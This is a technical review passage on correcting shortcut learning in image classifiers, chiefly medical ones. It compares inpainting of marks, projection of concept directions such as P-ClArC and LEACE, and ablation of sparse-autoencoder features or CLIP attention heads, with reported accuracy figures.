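The change is hard to notice by eye, but a network can rely on it. One detector of AI-edited images was 94.2% accurate on ordinary inpainted pictures and real ones. Its accuracy fell to 55.4% when Nebioglu and colleagues pasted the original pixels back outside the mask, even though the generated part was still there. Detectors learn specifically to find such traces, so a skin-lesion classifier may react to them much less. Still, pasting the original pixels back is easy and ensures that the edit changes only the masked region.

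The trace left by inpainting is a bigger risk in a training set. If only the benign images had patches and someone inpaints only those, every inpainted image is benign, and the classifier can learn the trace as a shortcut in place of the patch. Attia and Mukherjee avoided this by repainting images of both classes equally. They also gave the repainted skin some texture, because a flat colour would be an easy cue to learn. In their experiments, flat backgrounds destroyed the robustness that repainting was meant to provide.

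### Editing images at test time

Nauta and colleagues removed patches from benign test images and found that their classifier had partly based its "benign" answers on them. When they added patches to 361 malignant images, misdiagnoses rose significantly. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) found that ink has the opposite effect in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. In sets of 130 lesions, surgical markings raised a network's melanoma scores for harmless moles, which led to more false alarms.

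Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed figures for a repair of this kind. They trained a network on images without dark corners to recognise melanoma, then tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners, half of which showed melanomas. The table gives the results before and after Navier–Stokes inpainting of the corners.

| Dark corners | Accuracy | Melanomas identified | Other lesions identified |
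|---|---|---|---|
| All sizes | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.23 → 0.31 |
| Small | 0.59 → 0.58 | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.32 → 0.30 |
| Medium | 0.57 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.90 | 0.24 → 0.26 |
| Large | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.99 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.43 |

When the images had large dark corners, the network classified almost all of them as melanoma. It can't have learned this as a shortcut, because its training images had no dark corners. It seems to have responded to the darkness as it would to a dark lesion. Inpainting corrected the classification of about 180 of the 423 non-melanoma lesions, but the network then missed about 75 more of the 423 melanomas. It had probably classified some of those melanomas correctly only because of the corners. Others may have extended under the mask, so that the fill removed part of the lesion. Inpainting with the same masks on images of melanomas without dark corners would help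 distinguish these explanations.

These images have no clean counterparts, so a proper recovery score is impossible. The network was 82% accurate on unmarked validation images. Using that figure as a stand-in for clean accuracy, the recovery is (62 − 51)/(82 − 51), or about 0.35, for large corners and 0.08 for all sizes together. Both numbers are rough because the validation images show different lesions, and part of the lost accuracy may be due to the marked images being harder to classify. Even so, inpainting the corners seems to have left most of the problem unsolved.

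### Editing the training set

Mikolaj and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether an ultrasound scan showed the head, the abdomen, the femur or something else. The typed labels and the arrangement of the calipers on a scan reveal which one it shows. The researchers trained on 2,830 marked scans, first unedited and then with the marks removed in each of six ways, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows average accuracy on marked and unmarked scans from the same national database, and on unmarked scans from another country.

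| Training images | Marked scans | Unmarked scans | Scans from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Local average with noise | 95.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching (classical) | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| U-Net (learned) | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |
| GAN (learned) | 95.9% | 92.7% | 80.4% |

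All six methods helped on unmarked scans from the same database. Even black boxes helped, although they leave the position of every caliper visible. The two learned methods were no better than simple interpolation. Mikolaj and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned methods redraw the entire image, while the simple methods change only the marked pixels. The remaining difference between marked and unmarked scans may be due to image quality rather than the marks, since clinicians put text and calipers on their best images and the unmarked ones were of lower quality.

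None of the methods improved accuracy on the foreign scans. Those scans included earlier stages of pregnancy and a different mixture of "other" images, so the marks were probably not the main difficulty there. Mikolaj and colleagues also trained on a set of nearly the same size in which 23% of the scans had never been marked. This raised foreign accuracy from 80.5% to 84.7% without any editing. Editing the marked scans in that set lowered it to between 80.9% and 83.1%. Where images that were never marked are available, adding them may help more than a better inpainting method.

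In Attia and Mukherjee's experiment, editing the training images improved robustness without improving ordinary accuracy. On a balanced test set of 342 skin images, the network trained on repainted backgrounds was 83.6% accurate, against 84.8% for the original, a difference well within chance. Errors caused by the background fell almost fourfold. Some of that reduction may come from familiarity, because they measured these errors on images repainted in much the same way as the new training set, and the original network had never trained on such images.

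One can also add the mark to training images of both classes, so that it no longer predicts the class. Pewton and colleagues did this with realistic artificial dark corners, and accuracy on real ones was 0.61, compared with 0.59 for inpainting at test time. For large corners, inpainting was slightly better, at 0.62 against 0.60. The best result for large corners was 0.65, from a network trained on simpler, hard-edged artificial corners and tested on inpainted images.

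### What removal can destroy or miss

A mark that covers the task evidence is the hardest to remove safely. Hairs cross the border of a lesion, and calipers sit on the anatomy that the clinician measured. Any fill there is a guess, and a generative model's fill can be the most harmful because it looks real. Attia and Mukherjee decided against using a generative model partly because it might alter a lesion's border or pigment unnoticed, while the label stayed the same. The test for collateral damage on unmarked images should reveal such losses.

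Removing one mark can also leave another that predicts the same label. Skin images may contain a ruler, ink and dark corners, and the tone of the surrounding skin can also be a cue. Attia and Mukherjee cite an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a classifier trained on images with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark based on dermatologists' performance. Erasing the ruler would do little to correct a classifier that can use so many other cues. Recovery can miss this problem because the edit scores 1 for matching the clean counterpart, which contains the second cue too. Warning signs include a heatmap that still highlights the edge of the picture after the edit and low worst-group accuracy.

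The absence of a mark can also be a cue. If a large share of benign images have a coloured patch and no malignant ones do, a missing patch is weak evidence of cancer. *What is Missing? (2026)* examines this with artificial patches on all the benign training images. Training a network to ignore the presence of the patch helped, but training it to ignore both presence and absence gave the highest average accuracy on images without the original bias. Inpainting at test time cannot remove both cues, because every image either has the patch or lacks it. If a classifier has learned to use the patch's absence, inpainting over the patch may make it rate the image as more likely to be malignant.

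Some cues have no location to mask. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) looks for these by comparing three networks: the one under test, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected cue, such as a patient's sex. Each image is divided into regions, which are ranked by their importance to each network, and the ranks are combined over the whole test set. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the cue network's than the balanced network's ranking is, the tested network is probably using the cue. The regions responsible for the resemblance show where in the image it does so.

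When a few regions stand out, weakening them in the image can raise worst-group accuracy. But the method also identifies diffuse cues spread over much of the image. For example, a network can predict sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't point to the features that reveal it. A mask large enough to remove such a cue would also cover most of the evidence for the diagnosis.

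## Suppressing a direction in the representation

A mark spread over the whole picture, such as a change in brightness, cannot be masked out. Editing the representation can still target it, because the experimenter needs to know only which images contain the mark, not where it is. The simplest method finds the direction in which the mark shifts the activations, then sets every image's component along that direction to a value typical of unmarked images. Its success depends on how accurate the direction is and whether the classifier also uses that direction for its task.

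### Estimating the direction

The method starts with activation vectors from marked and unmarked images. Each vector a has a label t for whether the mark is present. The experiments in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* keep only each filter's highest value across the image, so the resulting direction does not depend on where the mark lies.

A concept activation vector is usually the weight vector of the linear classifier that separates the two sets. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show that this vector can point in the wrong direction, because the weights respond to the mark but also cancel out anything else that makes the two sets harder to separate.

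Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The mark adds 1 to the first and nothing to the second, while brightness adds a varying amount b to both. Unmarked images are then at (b, b) and marked ones at (1 + b, b). The first coordinate alone does not reliably identify the mark, because a bright unmarked image can have a higher value than a dark marked one. But the first coordinate minus the second is always 1 for marked images and 0 for unmarked ones. A linear classifier trained to detect the mark therefore learns the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from (1, 0), the direction in which the mark moves the activations.

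Removing the component along (1, −1) changes the mark's shift from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This halves the shift in the first coordinate and adds one in the second. The later layers then receive the same kind of shift that a slightly brighter image would produce.

The pattern-based alternative, the covariance method that Delzer and Bender describe, predicts each activation from the mark, whereas the linear classifier predicts the mark from the activations. The slope for each coordinate is its covariance with t divided by the variance of t, and these slopes form the direction. In the example, the direction is the difference between the two averages, which is (1, 0) because brightness averages out. This works only if the marked images are no brighter on average than the unmarked ones. Otherwise, the difference in brightness becomes part of the direction.

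The separating direction is also sensitive to scale. When Pahde and colleagues multiplied the mark's coordinate by 1,000 in a two-dimensional simulation, the classifier's weight vector rotated away from that coordinate's axis, because a tiny weight on such a large coordinate is enough to separate the sets. Rescaling the activations first helps, but people often skip this step. The pattern-based direction needs no rescaling and has no settings to tune.

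To test both methods on real networks, Pahde and colleagues planted marks in images so that they could measure exactly how each mark changed the activations. They used timestamps on photos of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and altered body parts on computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern-based direction was closer to the true change, and therefore better for removing the mark, while the separating direction was better at telling marked images from unmarked ones.

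In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) compared the pattern-based and separating directions on four marks and three networks. They measured each direction's agreement with the true change by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For a green box added beside the birds, in a ResNet18, the pattern-based direction scored 0.824 and the separating direction 0.101. When they estimated the directions from pairs of images that differed only in the mark, the pattern-based direction was closer to the true change in all 12 combinations of mark and network.

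With ordinary marked and unmarked images from the dataset, it was closer in only nine. The three exceptions were all in EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, where the pattern-based direction for band-aids scored −0.077 and was useless. Photographs with band-aids probably differ from photographs without them in many other ways. Planted pairs avoid most of this problem, although a planted object hides whatever is behind it, such as a bird's beak. Even with pairs, the band-aid direction in this network scored only 0.454, an angle of 63 degrees.

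### Projecting the direction out

Projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC, is the edit that Anders and colleagues built on concept activation vectors. Let v be the direction, scaled to length 1, and let μ be the average activation of unmarked images. The edit replaces a with the nearest point a′ that has the same position along v as μ, so that v·a′ = v·μ. The nearest such point differs from a only along v, so a′ = a − λv for some number λ. Substituting this into the condition gives v·a − λ = v·μ, and therefore λ = v·(a − μ). The edit is

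a′ = a − v vᵀ(a − μ)

If v = (0.6, 0.8), a = (3, 4) and μ = (1, 1), then a − μ = (2, 3), and its component along v is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88) from a gives a′ = (0.84, 1.12). Without the reference point μ, setting the component of a along v to zero would have given (0, 0), which may be far from anything the later layers received in training.

Suppose the task depends on the first coordinate, which the edit has lowered from 3 to 0.84. If the mark caused the whole shift of 3.6, the edit has restored the correct value exactly. If the image is unmarked and has these activations for other reasons, the whole drop of 2.16 is error. If the mark caused a shift of only 2 along v, the clean counterpart is at (1.8, 2.4), and the edit has removed 0.96 too much from the first coordinate. The formula gives the same result in all three cases because it uses only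 the image's position along v, not the cause of that position.

If a later layer computes a weighted sum u·a, the projection changes it by −(u·v) × v·(a − μ). The sum for an unmarked image therefore stays the same if u is perpendicular to v, or if the image is at the typical position along v. Anders and colleagues assume that all other concepts are perpendicular to the mark's direction and that unmarked images hardly vary along it.

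Bareeva and colleagues checked these assumptions and found that neither held. Clean pictures of one kind of bird were far along the green box's direction, because the box had appeared with that label in training. Clean skin images with pale skin or white patches were far along the direction for light reflections. In a network trained on ten kinds of bird, one mark's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the average direction for one class, so removing the mark's direction also removes much of the evidence for that class.

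To suppress several marks together, one can put their directions in the columns of a matrix V and replace v vᵀ with V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. The middle factor prevents the edit from removing the same component twice when two directions overlap. In either form, the projection is a fixed linear operation, so one can fold it into the weights of the next layer with almost no extra computation. But it then applies to every image, including the great majority that may have no mark.

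### Correcting only when the mark is likely to be present

The reactive variant first classifies the image normally, then reruns the later layers with the projection only if a condition holds. Bareeva and colleagues tested three conditions. The first requires the classifier to predict a class that the mark is known to favour, the second requires a linear classifier to detect the mark in the activations, and the third requires both. Their motivating example is a classifier that relies on striped hurdles to recognise horses. Suppressing the hurdle direction may also suppress stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras, so the correction should not run when the prediction is "zebra".

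In one experiment, they pasted a green box into a third of the training pictures of one kind of bird and relabelled those pictures as a second kind. The networks learned to predict the second kind whenever the box was present. In another, they trained networks on ISIC 2019, suppressed the directions for band-aids, skin markings and reflections, and tested the resulting networks on images with added reflections. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then on marked images.

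| Images and network | Uncorrected | Always project | Class condition | Mark detected | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet18 | 98.8 / 12.1 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 40.1 / 100.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 | 97.6 / 97.0 |
| Birds, VGG16 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 59.9 / 0.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 | 95.2 / 3.0 | 98.8 / 27.3 |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 91.6 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 | 99.4 / 3.0 | 99.4 / 6.1 |
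| Skin, ResNet18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.6 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 83.5 / 59.8 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Requiring both conditions helps most clearly on clean images. Unconditional projection lowered clean accuracy in all six rows, by between 8 and 59 points, while requiring both conditions never lowered it by more than 1.2 points. Suppressing ten marks at once in networks trained on ten kinds of bird made the difference even larger. In the ResNet18, unconditional projection reduced clean accuracy from 93.3% to 3.6%, which is worse than guessing, but accuracy stayed at 93.3% with both conditions.

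Results on marked images are much less consistent. Only the bird experiment with ResNet18 came close to full recovery, reaching about 0.98 when the correction depended on detecting the mark. The class condition did not help there, because every clean bird of the second kind also triggered it. In the other two networks, no version of the correction restored any accuracy on marked birds, and some reduced it. Adding a condition can limit the damage from a poor direction but does not improve the direction itself.

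For the skin images, the class condition gave recoveries of about 0.28 in ResNet18, 0.46 in VGG16 and 0.28 in EfficientNet-B0. Unconditional projection gave 0.62 in VGG16 but negative recoveries in the other two networks. Every image in the marked test set had a reflection, so a detector could lower the recovery only by missing some of them. VGG16's reflection detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but the correction that relied on it restored much less accuracy than unconditional projection. The detector had learned from natural reflections and probably missed many of the planted ones.

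### Erasing everything a linear classifier can detect

After one projection, a new linear classifier may still detect the mark. To address this, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect the mark, projects out that classifier's direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

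In the brightness example, the first round removes (1, −1) and leaves the marked images with a shift of (0.5, 0.5). Given enough images, the second round detects this shift and removes (1, 1), which leaves no information. A real layer has many more dimensions, but every round still removes another direction that may contain task evidence. Bareeva and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues in which INLP removed task-relevant features along with spurious ones.

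Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, reaches the same goal in one step, and with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations. For a mark that is either present or absent, it combines the two kinds of direction. Let p be the pattern-based direction and w the weights of a least-squares linear classifier for the mark. The edit is

a′ = a − p wᵀ(a − μ) / (wᵀp)

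It measures the amount of the mark along w but subtracts it along p. In the brightness example, w is (1, −1) and p is (1, 0). If μ is the average of the unmarked images, the edit turns (1 + b, b) into (b, b) and leaves unmarked images unchanged, so it removes the mark perfectly. P-ClArC with the correct direction (1, 0) would also remove the mark, but it would set the first coordinate of every image to the same value and lose the brightness information there. (LEACE normally uses the average of all images as μ, which shifts every result by the same constant.)

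The guarantee holds because the edit gives marked and unmarked images the same average activation, so any weighted sum of the activations also has the same average in both groups. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, the average loss in a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average score. Therefore, no linear classifier can predict the mark with a lower expected loss than one that gives every image the same score. P-ClArC has the same guarantee if v is exactly the difference between the two averages, although it usually changes the activations more.

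This guarantee applies to one layer, to linear classifiers, and to images like those used for the estimate. The rest of the network is usually nonlinear, so it may still recover the mark. Suppose a watermark is light on dark photographs and dark on light ones, and that it raises one activation, x, from 0 to 1 in half of the marked images and lowers it to −1 in the other half. The average is 0 with or without the mark, so LEACE doesn't change this activation. But two ReLU units in the next layer can compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), which add up to 1 for every marked image and 0 for every unmarked one.

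If the edit comes just before the final layer, the logits are linear in the edited activations, so the mark can't change the average logits. It can still change individual predictions. For example, the watermark could raise a logit in half of the images and lower it in the rest. Erasing any estimated direction also removes evidence of the class when the mark and the class are strongly correlated in the images used for the estimate.

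### Results on medical images

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports the largest set of results for projection, covering three kinds of medical image. In each dataset, the researchers added a mark to some images of a single class, then trained three models that had been pretrained on ImageNet: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B-16).

| Dataset | Images | Planted mark | Natural marks |
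|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions) | 25,331 | Black microscope circle on 20% of melanomas | Band-aids, rulers, skin markings, reflections |
| HyperKvasir (images of the gut) | 10,662 | Timestamp on 10% of images showing disease | Insertion tubes |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 28,878 | Extra brightness in 10% of images showing an enlarged heart | Pacemakers |

The researchers tested the corrected networks on clean images and on versions with the mark planted in every class. Besides P-ClArC and its reactive form, they tried two corrections that train the network further. RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to changes along the mark's direction, and RRR ("right for the right reasons") penalises its sensitivity to the marked pixels. RRR needs a mask, so they did not use it for brightness. The table again gives clean accuracy, then marked accuracy, in per cent.

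| Network and mark | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | RRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, circle | 85 / 25 | 42 / 58 | 84 / 59 | 82 / 64 | 82 / 73 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 97 / 67 | 78 / 88 | 97 / 89 | 96 / 95 | 97 / 96 |
| VGG16, brightness | 83 / 53 | 77 / 78 | 83 / 78 | 83 / 82 | – |
| ResNet50, circle | 87 / 28 | 82 / 59 | 87 / 60 | 86 / 76 | 84 / 51 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 97 / 62 | 83 / 92 | 97 / 92 | 97 / 96 | 97 / 82 |
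| ResNet50, brightness | 81 / 44 | 72 / 76 | 81 / 76 | 82 / 79 | – |
| ViT, circle | 81 / 27 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 30 | 81 / 31 | 77 / 59 |
| ViT, timestamp | 93 / 42 | 93 / 43 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 42 | 92 / 54 |
| ViT, brightness | 80 / 25 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 32 | 80 / 31 | – |

In the two convolutional networks, P-ClArC recovered 53% to 86% of the lost accuracy. Its collateral damage ranged from 5 to 43 points and was highest for the microscope circle in VGG16. The reactive version removed nearly all of this damage and did as well or slightly better on marked images. It performed better here than in Bareeva and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because these planted marks were easier to detect. Further training usually did even better on marked images.

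In the vision transformer, P-ClArC recovered between 0.02 and 0.13 of the loss. A linear classifier on the transformer's last layer separated brightened X-rays from normal ones perfectly, so the difficulty was not in detecting the mark. RR-ClArC reduced the transformer's measured sensitivity along each mark's direction to 0.00, yet accuracy on marked images rose by no more than 6 points. The marks must therefore have affected the output in ways that these directions did not capture.

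The researchers also applied the method to heart recordings, adding a constant signal to the first second of one of the twelve channels. Before correction, the network wrongly diagnosed a thickened heart muscle in 43% of the marked recordings from patients without the condition. P-ClArC reduced this to 2% without lowering accuracy on clean recordings.

All of these scores are for planted marks. For rulers, pacemakers and other natural marks, the paper reports how well a direction detects the mark but not how accurate the classifier is after correction.

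### When one direction is enough

If a mark only moves activations along v, by any amount c, P-ClArC removes it completely, because a and a + cv have the same projection. The classifier then gives the same output for an image with and without the mark, so its clean and marked accuracies must be equal after the correction. For brightness in VGG16, the two accuracies were 77% and 78%, which suggests that one direction captured nearly all of the effect. For the microscope circle in the ResNet50, they were 82% and 59%, which means much of the circle's effect must have been outside that direction. Equal accuracies do not prove that a correction is good, because one that destroyed all the evidence would also make them equal.

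Suppressing a single direction is most likely to be enough when the mark changes every image in much the same way and the task depends little on that direction. The constant signal in the heart recordings seems to meet both conditions. Brightness in the chest X-rays meets the first condition better than the second, since P-ClArC lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 9 points in the convolutional networks.

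A direction estimated from one class may also fail in another. Anders and colleagues trained a network to classify faces as male or female and found that it used shirt collars as evidence for "male". Few of the women in the dataset wore collars, so the researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men alone. The projection reduced the network's reliance on collars in those pictures, but also on visible ears, which often appeared with collars. It did not reliably reduce the influence of collars in pictures of women. The projection corrected a large share of the network's errors and spoiled a smaller share of its correct answers, but 94% of the answers had been correct, so it spoiled more answers than it corrected and overall accuracy fell.

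### Choosing the layer

The best layer depends on the mark. In VGG16 trained on ImageNet, Anders and colleagues compared projections after the fourth and tenth layers of the convolutional part. The earlier layer was better for removing a laptop lid that appeared at the same angle in many of the laptop pictures. The later layer was better for mannequin heads, which varied in position and pose across pictures of stoles, and for band-aids beside skin lesions. Early activations stay close to the pixels, while later ones represent an object more consistently wherever it appears.

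If a mark is badly defined, projection can suppress different features at different layers. In one example, all the stole pictures with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. Projection at the earlier layer mainly reduced the influence of the corners, but at the later layer it mainly reduced the influence of the stole, which the network was supposed to recognise.

These comparisons rely largely on heatmaps because the numerical tests on ImageNet and ISIC 2019 were partly circular. Anders and colleagues simulated a marked image by adding the mark's direction to an image's activations, then projected out the same direction, which cancels the added shift whatever the direction represents. At the input layer of their skin-lesion network, adding the band-aid direction lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.38, and projecting it out raised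 that probability to 0.83, even though the direction did not represent band-aids properly at that layer. They recognised this problem and used the heatmaps to check what each direction represented. Measuring recovery directly would require images with the mark in the pixels.

Testing how well a linear classifier detects the mark at each layer can narrow the choice of layer. In VGG16, the classifier's average precision for pacemakers was 0.16 at the fourth convolutional layer, 0.87 at the tenth and 0.82 at the thirteenth. For timestamps, it was highest at the fourth layer, at 0.85, and fell to 0.43 by the thirteenth. A layer where the mark is hard to detect is unlikely to give a good direction, but the vision transformer results show that easy detection does not guarantee a successful repair.

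In a vision transformer, if an edit changes only the class token in a middle layer, later attention layers can copy the mark's trace back from the image patches. Suppressing a single direction in every token will still leave part of the trace if the mark takes several forms, such as band-aids of different colours and shapes, that shift the activations in different directions. Removing such a mark may require suppressing several directions, and a sparse autoencoder can supply candidates without a separate set of labelled images for each form.

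## Switching off sparse features or attention heads

Words written on an object can vary in content, handwriting and position, so one direction is unlikely to capture them all. Experimenters can instead use a sparse autoencoder to switch off every feature that responds to text. In a vision transformer, they can also switch off the attention heads that carry information about text into the class token. Researchers have tested both edits mainly on written words that mislead CLIP.

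### A sparse-feature ablation step by step

At the chosen layer, the autoencoder encodes each token's activation a as an amount of each feature. The experimenter sets the amounts for the mark's features to zero. The autoencoder then adds up the remaining features, each multiplied by its amount, and the constant b. The later layers use this sum in place of a.

Suppose a = (2.0, 1.0, 0.3) and b is zero. The dictionary has a feature for the mark along the first coordinate and a feature for the object along the second, but none for the third. The autoencoder assigns these features amounts of 1.8 and 1.0, so its reconstruction is (1.8, 1.0, 0) and its error is (0.2, 0, 0.3). Zeroing the mark's feature and decoding gives (0, 1.0, 0). Adding the error back gives (0.2, 1.0, 0.3), which is the original activation minus 1.8 along the first coordinate.

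Leaving out the error removes the mark, along with whatever the third coordinate represented, which may be evidence for the task. Including the error preserves that evidence but also keeps a tenth of the mark. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) explain in *Aligned Training* that the usual penalty on active features makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate their amounts, so subtracting a feature tends to leave some of it behind.

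The reconstruction error can be large enough to matter. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained autoencoders on two vision transformers that left between 4.5% and 10.5% of the variance in the activations unexplained. An edit that drops the error removes this unexplained part from every image's activations, whether or not the image has the mark. If the edit keeps the error, the activations stay the same for any image where none of the selected features is active. This is an advantage over projecting out a direction, which moves every image to the same position along that direction.

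### Choosing the features

The simplest way to select features is to compare their average activations. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) select a feature if its average activation on images with the mark exceeds that on images without it by more than a threshold τ. They try many values of τ and choose one using validation images.

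This rule can miss relevant features. A feature that responds only to the word "tiger" will hardly raise the average over images with a hundred different words, although it may determine the label whenever that word appears. The rule can also select useful features: if every word is on a sticky note, it will select a feature for white paper, which the classifier may need for recognising envelopes.

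Some selected features may have little influence on the output. When Joseph and colleagues amplified 12,000 features in CLIP's last layer, one at a time, only 1,322 moved its probabilities strongly towards a small group of words.

Guo and colleagues give an example of why a feature's activity is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose two activations always rise and fall together, but the later layers use only the second. A feature along the first is then perfectly correlated with the output, yet switching it off changes nothing. The gradient of the output shows this, because it measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. Switching off a feature with amount c and direction d is predicted to change the output by −c times the gradient along d. One backward pass gives the gradient needed for every feature.

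In experiments on language models, the gradient-based estimate had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that changed the output, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear model fitted to the activations. In three of the four language models, about a third of the selected features had an effect according to the gradient but almost no effect according to the linear model. Nearly all of these features were never active on the last token, the only one the linear model used. Selecting features from a vision transformer's class token alone can lead to the same mistake, since a feature for a watermark may be active only on the patches the watermark covers.

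### Written words in CLIP

To find text features, Joseph and colleagues printed misleading words on pictures from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and applied their selection rule to CLIP's last layer. To catch features the rule had missed, they added any whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. This threshold is low, although two random directions in 768 dimensions would rarely reach it. The final list had 495 of the dictionary's 49,152 features.

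They tested the edit on three sets of pictures, mostly photographs of objects with a misleading word on a sticky note. The table compares it with Defense-Prefix, which trains an extra token to go before the class name in CLIP's text encoder.

| Test set | Images | Unedited | Features off | Defense-Prefix | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PAINT | 110 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
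| Materzyńska and colleagues' set | 180 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The gains amount to about 60, 4 and 45 more correct answers, so the PAINT result, a gain of only 4, could easily be chance. The other two are more convincing, especially because the researchers found the features using printed words and tested them largely on handwritten ones. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. We can't convert the gains into recoveries because we don't have accuracies for the same objects without the notes.

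Joseph and colleagues also tried the method on two marks that are harder to separate from the task. When CLIP classified celebrities' faces as male or female, switching off features for blond hair raised worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 81.1%. All the percentages for that group are multiples of 1/180, so it probably contained 180 faces, and about six more were classified correctly. On the land birds and water birds with misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. Allowing the other groups to lose up to four percentage points of accuracy raised it to 36.6%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

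### One feature for each ImageNet class

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a way to select features by their effect on a prediction. The researchers train an autoencoder on every layer of a vision transformer. For a given image, they use gradients to find the few features in the last layer that most affect the class score. They then find the features in the previous layer that most affect these, and continue back to the first layer. The selected features are few enough for a person to inspect.

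In the "freight car" class, for example, a feature near the end of the network depended on earlier features for containers, wheels and graffiti. For each of seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts, the researchers examined one image, identified the spurious feature and switched it off. They measured how well the class score separated pictures of the object from pictures of the spurious cue alone, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 84.9% to 84.8%.

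SpuFix, a method that analyses all the training images of each class, achieved an AUC of 0.917. Editing one feature found from one image therefore improved AUC about four fifths as much as SpuFix did. But AUC measures how the scores rank the pictures, so we can't tell from this result how many wrong labels the edit corrected. Single features may also have less effect elsewhere, as they did in Sharma's aircraft experiments.

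### Switching off the heads that carry text

Only attention can move information from the image patches to the class token, so a written word has to pass through some of the heads to affect CLIP's label. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for the depth at which this happens by training linear classifiers on the class token at each layer of several CLIP models. In the early layers, the classifiers could barely identify a word printed on the picture. Their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer, whereas information about the object built up gradually.

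To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to the image fell on the patches with text:

score = attention to text patches / attention to all image patches

They then went down the ranking, testing whether switching off each head, along with those already on the list, improved accuracy on ImageNet-100 training pictures with misleading words. If it did, they added the head to the list. Otherwise they skipped it. They stopped after ten skipped heads in a row, or when switching off the next head would have lowered accuracy on clean pictures to a full point below the original. The smallest model had 8 of its 144 heads on the list. ViT-L had the largest share, with 29 of 288 heads (10%).

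The edit sets each listed head's contribution to the class token to zero but leaves its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. It needs no training and adds no computation when classifying an image.

Hufe and colleagues also tried editing the input, using the same models and pictures. They ran a text detector on each picture and heavily blurred every box it found. The table gives percentage accuracy on ImageNet-100 and the recoveries calculated from it.

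| Model | Clean | With words | Blurred | Heads off | Recovery, blurred | Recovery, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 80.0 | 75.3 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 80.8 | 78.6 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Blurring recovered more than switching off the heads in all five models, with a recovery gap of 0.06 to 0.30. Doing both was no better than blurring alone, apart from a negligible gain of 0.02 points in ViT-H. The mistakes left after blurring probably have some other cause, such as a word or a blurred box hiding part of the object. Neither edit did much harm on clean pictures, where the largest loss was 0.7 points with the heads off and 0.3 with blurring.

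This test suits blurring because software printed the words in standard fonts, which a text detector finds easily. On the three sets with sticky notes, switching off the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points, but Hufe and colleagues did not report results for blurring on those sets.

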